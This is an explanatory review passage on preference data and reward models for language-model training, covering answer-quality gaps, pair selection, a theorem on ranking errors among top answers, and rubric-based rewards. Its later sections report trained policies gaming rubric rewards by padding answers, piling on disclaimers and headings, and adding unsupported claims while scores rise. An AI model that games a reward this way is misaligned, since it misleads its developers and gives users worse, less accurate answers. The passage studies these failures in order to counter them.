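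The gains from improving the preferred answers levelled off once those answers were as good as what the trained model could already write.

Two of the 21 datasets made the 8-billion-parameter model worse. In these datasets, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected answers came from models with 32 or 14 billion. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. Even the rejected answers were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model could write, so it may have been learning to avoid good answers. The same pairs might have been useful for a stronger model, although the study did not test that.

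A proof in the same study shows how two poor teachers can improve a better student. In a simplified setting, a student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Both teachers make many mistakes, but the difference between them still points towards the truth, and with many parameters the remaining errors are usually unrelated to the student's own. The useful part of the signal is proportional to:

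(a₁ − a₂) · (1 − a₀²)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₀ measure how well the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student agree with the truth, with 1 for perfect agreement. The second factor shrinks as the student improves, so a better student gets less useful signal from the same comparisons. The factor is 0.75 for a student with an agreement of 0.5 and about 0.1 for a student with an agreement of 0.95, so the same pair of teachers provides about an eighth as much useful signal to the second student.

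Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that the value of a pair depends on the model being trained. They estimated each pair's influence, which is the amount that training on the pair would lower the loss on a separate set of preference pairs. The estimate is high if the parameter changes that would lower the loss on the pair would also lower it on the separate set.

One study computed the influence of each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two small models, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third. Training on the least influential third worsened predictions on test pairs. The most influential third helped at first, but then the models overfitted to a narrow group of preferences. Only the middle third steadily improved predictions.

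Computing influence took about 10 hours for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two measures that took five minutes. One is the policy's margin between the two answers. The other is how much the loss on the pair falls when the policy also trains on the separate set. They kept pairs in the middle range on both measures. The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting versions on UltraFeedback test prompts.

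| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| 64% of pairs, selected with an outside reward model | 82.7% | 64.2% |
| 64% of pairs, selected for the model in training | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Only the pairs that this selection dropped | 64.3% | 54.8% |

Selecting pairs for a particular model worked best, but selecting them with an outside reward model achieved much of the same gain. Some pairs must therefore be better or worse for both models, perhaps because their labels are right or wrong. The selections overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families, which supports the idea that a pair's value also depends on the model. Training each model on the pairs selected for another would test this more directly.

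Deng and colleagues found that the widest margins often work best, which seems to conflict with the success of the middle range. But they measured margins with a separate small model, while Zhang and colleagues used the policy itself after an initial round of training. A wide margin in a separate model may indicate that the label is reliable, whereas one in the policy means the policy has already learned the distinction, so DPO gives the pair little weight.

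### Ways to obtain wider gaps

If a model's best answers are too close in quality, a developer can pair them with answers from a weaker model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using its own answers as the preferred ones and a smaller Llama model's answers as the rejected ones. The average over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training the model to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

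In a larger test, the researchers used no votes and labelled every answer by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the corresponding answer by a 1.5-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o's judgments matched 80.5% of these labels. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on them raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave a slightly lower average of 63.0, and GPT-4o's ratings alone for that data had cost about $10,000.

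A model can also learn the wrong lesson from consistent differences between two other models' answers. In another experiment from the study, the preferred answer in each pair had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two, both fewer than the 5.9 the model averaged before training. After training, it averaged 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Similarly, if a weaker model writes shorter answers, training against it could produce ever longer ones. Developers should therefore check which features separate the two models' answers before training on them.

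Comparing answers to different prompts, rather than to the same one, also usually widens the gap in quality, because some prompts tend to get better answers than others. Sun and colleagues prove that judges would then label more pairs correctly, provided the quality of answers to each prompt follows a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution and judges' accuracy depends only on the gap.

In one of their examples, answers to the same prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and judges label 67.5% of pairs of these answers correctly. If the average quality also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, then by their formula judges would correctly label 72.5% of pairs drawn from different prompts.

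However, half of the variation in those wider gaps comes from the prompts. A vote for a good answer to an easy question over a weak answer to a hard one partly trains the reward model to recognize easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Judges may also find it harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a birthday poem and an explanation of the sky, which would break the assumption that only the gap affects their accuracy. Ordinary DPO can't use such pairs directly, because it relies on canceling a term that depends on the prompt, and that term cancels only when both answers share a prompt.

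A developer can also leave the pairs as they are and record how strongly judges prefer one answer. Preference strength is informative, since reward models matched judges' choices in the Llama 2 data far more often when the preference was strong than when it was weak. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses preference strength to train reward models without assuming that judges can express it as an exact number. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences wider margins.

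Suppose judges strongly prefer A to B and slightly prefer C to D. The ResponseRank loss is 0.72 if the reward model assigns margins of 2 and 1, and 1.53 if it assigns 1 and 2. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the right order of strengths from the wrong one. ResponseRank can rank comparisons by strength only within groups made under similar conditions, such as those by the same judge. This matters when the developer infers strength from how quickly people decide, because some judges are slow even when they are sure.

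Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of how strong a preference is on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of each pair. Agreement among the judges worked best and raised the score on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary loss. It also matched the ordinary loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The judges' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did not help, possibly because the judges also had to fill in several other fields for each pair.

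A unanimous vote among four judges is good evidence of a wide gap between two outputs, but not proof. If each judge has a 55% chance of preferring the better output, all four agree 13% of the time, and if that chance is 95%, they agree 81% of the time.

Collecting repeated votes also takes more work than the 30% saving suggests. A developer who now collects one vote per pair would need four, so even with 30% fewer pairs, they would collect 2.8 times as many votes. Using agreement therefore makes most sense when the repeated votes already exist.

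## Why telling great answers from good ones can still matter

Someone who wants one birthday poem can settle for any good one. The case against settling for "good enough" in training has four premises:

1. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are the best.
2. Every reward model makes errors.
3. As training continues, the policy mostly writes answers that the reward model scores near the top, so errors about those answers do the most damage.
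4. Reward models make more errors about excellent answers, because such answers are rare in the data they learn from.

If all four hold and a developer stops comparing answers once they are good, the reward model will be least reliable on the answers that training favours.

Few people dispute the first two premises. Together they explain reward over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this pattern in 2023: optimizing against a learned reward model raised quality at first, then lowered it. A theorem in *Chasing the Tail* addresses the third premise. The fourth fits Bai and colleagues' finding that their reward model was less accurate on pairs of high-scoring answers.

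### A theorem about errors at the top

The theorem starts from DPO's formula for a fully trained policy, π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). It measures an answer's true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to its rank among the original model's answers to the same prompt. The reward model, or proxy, produces its own ranking on the same scale. If t(u) is the true rank of the answer that the proxy places at rank *u*, the trained policy beats the original model with probability:

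win rate = ∫ t(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The exponential factor gives much more weight to the answers the proxy ranks highest. With β at 0.1, the top answer gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the bottom one, and half of the trained policy's output comes from the proxy's top 7%. Ranking the worst answers in the wrong order would therefore have almost no effect.

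The KL divergence from the original model depends on β but not on the proxy's errors, so proxies can be compared at the same distance from the original model. The table gives the formula's results for four proxies. The first ranks everything correctly. The second ranks only the top 40% correctly and reverses the order of everything below, and the third does the same with the top 10%. The fourth reverses the order of the top half and ranks the bottom half correctly.

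| β | KL divergence | All correct | Only top 40% correct | Only top 10% correct | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 61% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 77% | 49% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 89% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 52% |

For comparison, always taking the truly best of 50 answers gives a KL divergence of about 2.9. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that ranking just the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate divergence, and that ranking the top 40% correctly is nearly enough at every divergence. The last column shows over-optimization, with the win rate climbing to 63% and then falling as training continues.

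The proof relies on some strong assumptions. The proxy may reorder answers, but its scores must have the same uniform distribution as the true ones, so it can't give many answers the same score. It must also give equally good answers the same score, which rules out a preference for length that has nothing to do with quality. And training must reach the exact optimum.

The uniform scale also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. If the proxy reverses the order of the top 10% and ranks everything else correctly, the win rate at a β of 0.02 is 92% instead of 98%. But if all the answers in that top 10% are within the chooser's tolerance of each other, the policy loses less than that tolerance.

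A different error does much more harm. If the proxy puts the worst 1% of answers at the very top and ranks the other 99% correctly, the win rate at the same β falls to 60%. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for bad answers that seem excellent, but a weaker reason to settle the order of answers that really are excellent, unless the differences between them are large enough to matter.

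### Training with better criteria

*Chasing the Tail* tested its advice with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and weighted each one from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked it to improve the rubric so that the rubric could tell them apart.

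"Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the most elaborate version, the researchers collected answers from 16 leading models and revised the rubric four times, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric and compared its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B. The last column of the table shows scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

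| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between using one good pair and one great pair could be partly chance, but the 12-point rise on health prompts from one good pair to four diverse great ones is much too large to be explained by chance. Some of this rise may come from using four pairs instead of one. In longer training runs, the policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early, then declined quickly, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline.

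GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. The researchers used one model for both so that differences in taste between two models couldn't affect the results. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's.

Greater accuracy in comparing top answers also does not always lead to a better policy. On pairs from the stronger Qwen model, rubrics refined with four diverse pairs agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly less often (by 1.3 percentage points) than those refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, yet the rubrics from the diverse pairs produced the better policy.

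Collecting votes on great answers was not enough. The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on GPT-4.1's votes between pairs of answers to the health prompts. The resulting policy won 26.8% of comparisons when the pairs came from the base model, but only 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers. More votes might have helped, since other teams have trained successfully on millions of pairs.

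### Large gaps or high scores

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" (2023) states that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving Llama 2. The paper presents this statement with a table of accuracies, not a training experiment. The statement concerns the size of the gap between two answers, while the theorem concerns how highly the answers score, so the two need not conflict, though they seem to. Two fluent medical answers can both score near the top even though one contains a fatal dose, and ranking that pair correctly matters on either view.

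Where the two views conflict, which one to follow depends on how far training goes. In the table of win rates, the proxy that reverses the top half still places each answer in the correct half. With light training (a β of 0.5), it reaches 60%, while the proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly reaches 45%, which is worse than no training. With heavier training (a β of 0.05), the first proxy reaches 55% and the second 84%. Llama 2's advice therefore suits light training of a model that still writes many poor answers, and the advice from *Chasing the Tail* suits heavier training.

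A reward model also has to distinguish between the answers the policy currently writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow if the rewards for those answers hardly vary, however accurate the reward model is. The same reward model can thus teach a weak policy quickly and a strong one slowly. Slow learning does little harm if a strong policy's answers differ by less than the developer's tolerance, but if they differ in important ways that the reward model doesn't detect, the policy stops improving too soon.

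*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful for training, and proposes accuracy measures that give more weight to the harmful ones. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with performance was sometimes still weak.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores mainly by writing longer answers. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer length much more stable. A higher score on RewardBench, an accuracy test for reward models, did not always lead to a better policy.

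### Finding differences that a vote misses

Criteria can tell the judge what to look for, which a plain vote doesn't do. *Chasing the Tail* gives an example in which a medical prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes and called it an emergency, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the answers did. With this and other changes to the rubric, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

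Criteria written without seeing the answers can make a judge worse. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write a rubric from each prompt alone and use it to pick the best answer. Its accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. In a sample of the failures, the most common problems were missing criteria and criteria that were too rigid or did not fit the answers.

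Yue and colleagues then had a stronger model study 100 cases from each subject area, including the judge's past verdicts, the correct choices and explanations of them. The model used these to write one reusable guide per area on what to check and in what order. With the guides, the same judge reached 70.5% on new cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger judge, improved from 68.3% to 86.8%.

**Critiques.** A judge can also write down each answer's faults before choosing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics for medical questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. Using the rubrics, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they had to count false claims and justify ratings for completeness, accuracy,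 conciseness, relevance and safety, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The experiment did not test the judges with neither rubrics nor written critiques, so removing the rubrics may explain some of the reversal.

Expert knowledge can help by identifying which points decide a case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the answers against two sets of criteria. Training raised the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria from a consensus of doctors, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which requires that advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. No doctor read the answers,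 so this is evidence for expert criteria more than for expert votes.

### How policies exploit criteria

Both medical experiments found that a policy can meet more criteria while its answers get worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues traced it to what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried only 8.6%. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good one should include.

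During training, the policy met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given prompt, versions of the answer that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy was apparently producing more claims at about the same error rate. The extra errors are still bad for a patient who acts on one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, which don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

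The findings also weaken part of the evidence for *Chasing the Tail*. In the run where critiquing judges preferred the untrained model, training still raised the HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.316. The rise from 0.291 to 0.351 in *Chasing the Tail* therefore doesn't establish that the answers became better overall.

A weak checker makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o mini decided which criteria an answer met, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. Often the answer had met only part of a criterion, or had implied something without stating it. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with this stronger checker, so more accurate checking alone did not solve the problem.

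*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. If every criterion earns points separately, a policy can make up for a missed diagnosis with easy advice about drinking water. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

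They then kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only when all the criteria in a group were met. This raised the trained model's score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Halving the length limit, which made answers 42% shorter, raised it only to 27.1. Adding up points is therefore part of the cause, but even with grouped criteria, the model scored far below the 54.1 it had scored before training.

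The damage also depends on the subject. In creative and other writing, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other strongly preferred the untrained one.

### Remedies

The most effective remedies count the cost of everything an answer adds. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine the share of criteria met, *R*, with the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, *P*:

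reward = 2PR / (P + R)

A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the criteria. Sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it, so repetition doesn't help. If an answer meets half of the criteria and eight of its ten sentences are necessary, its reward is 0.62. Adding ten unnecessary sentences would lower the reward to 0.44, whereas an ordinary rubric would still give 0.5.

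The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. GPT-5.4 judged the win rates against the untrained model without seeing a rubric.

| Reward used in training | Criteria met | Average characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
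| Rubric with more weight on what to avoid | 36.4% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Rubric with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Overall comparison with the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Combined reward | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Adding or reweighting criteria barely helped. A plain comparison worked almost as well as the combined reward, although the policy it produced met fewer criteria. The judge in that comparison had instructions to consider coverage, necessity and correctness together, and gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Criteria can help a judge notice a difference that a vote misses, but an overall comparison can catch faults that no criterion covers. Language models did all the judging, so it is uncertain whether people would agree.

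*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly supports judging the whole answer. Its method, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups and gives no credit for a group if the answer makes a specified serious mistake. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8. Having the judge read the whole original list and give a single score did about as well, at 36.7. ProRubric adds up points across groups, so a policy can still gain by writing more.

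Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so the same trick won't earn the policy points every time. They trained Qwen3-8B and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it on separate benchmarks. When training used all the criteria, the model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Leaving out half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

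This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 percentage points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with every criterion in use. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers did worse than making no change, with a late medical average of 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit those same criteria. A criterion that separates current answers well can therefore become a poor training target.

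### Choosing once and training repeatedly

In a one-off choice, a wrong pick affects only that answer. But the loss is small only if all the candidates are good, and a larger set gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad answer that looks good.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) examined this risk in best-of-n sampling. When one reward model chose among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy with 32 candidates was 17.8 percentage points below its peak, which came with fewer candidates. For programs by Llama 3 8B, the drop was only 1.1 points. The highest-scoring wrong programs generally looked polished, so a quick read would not have exposed them. Running tests on the chosen program would be a better safeguard than collecting more votes on its style.

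The same error can build up over repeated rounds of training. *CARE* (2026) extends the argument of *Chasing the Tail* to rewards that developers update during training. Each round multiplies the odds of one answer over another by an exponential of their difference in reward, so persistent errors about answers that keep scoring near the top can eventually outweigh a true difference. In that case, correcting the reward model once, before training starts, is not enough.

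Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the worse sky explanation 0.08 higher in every round. With β at 0.1, five rounds multiply the odds of the worse answer by 55. If the error were equally likely to favor either answer in each round, five rounds would typically change the odds by a factor of about 6. Fresh votes on the current policy's answers can stop an error from persisting.

Even at odds of 55 to 1, the loss on these two explanations is at most 0.08. The larger danger is that each round produces new answers with a little more of whatever the reward model overrates, such as length. These losses add up, as they do for a chooser who keeps swapping one answer for another that seems just as good. If every round made the answers worse by 0.08, judges would hardly notice the change between versions, but after 25 rounds 88% of them would prefer the original. The developer therefore also has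 to compare the latest version with the original.
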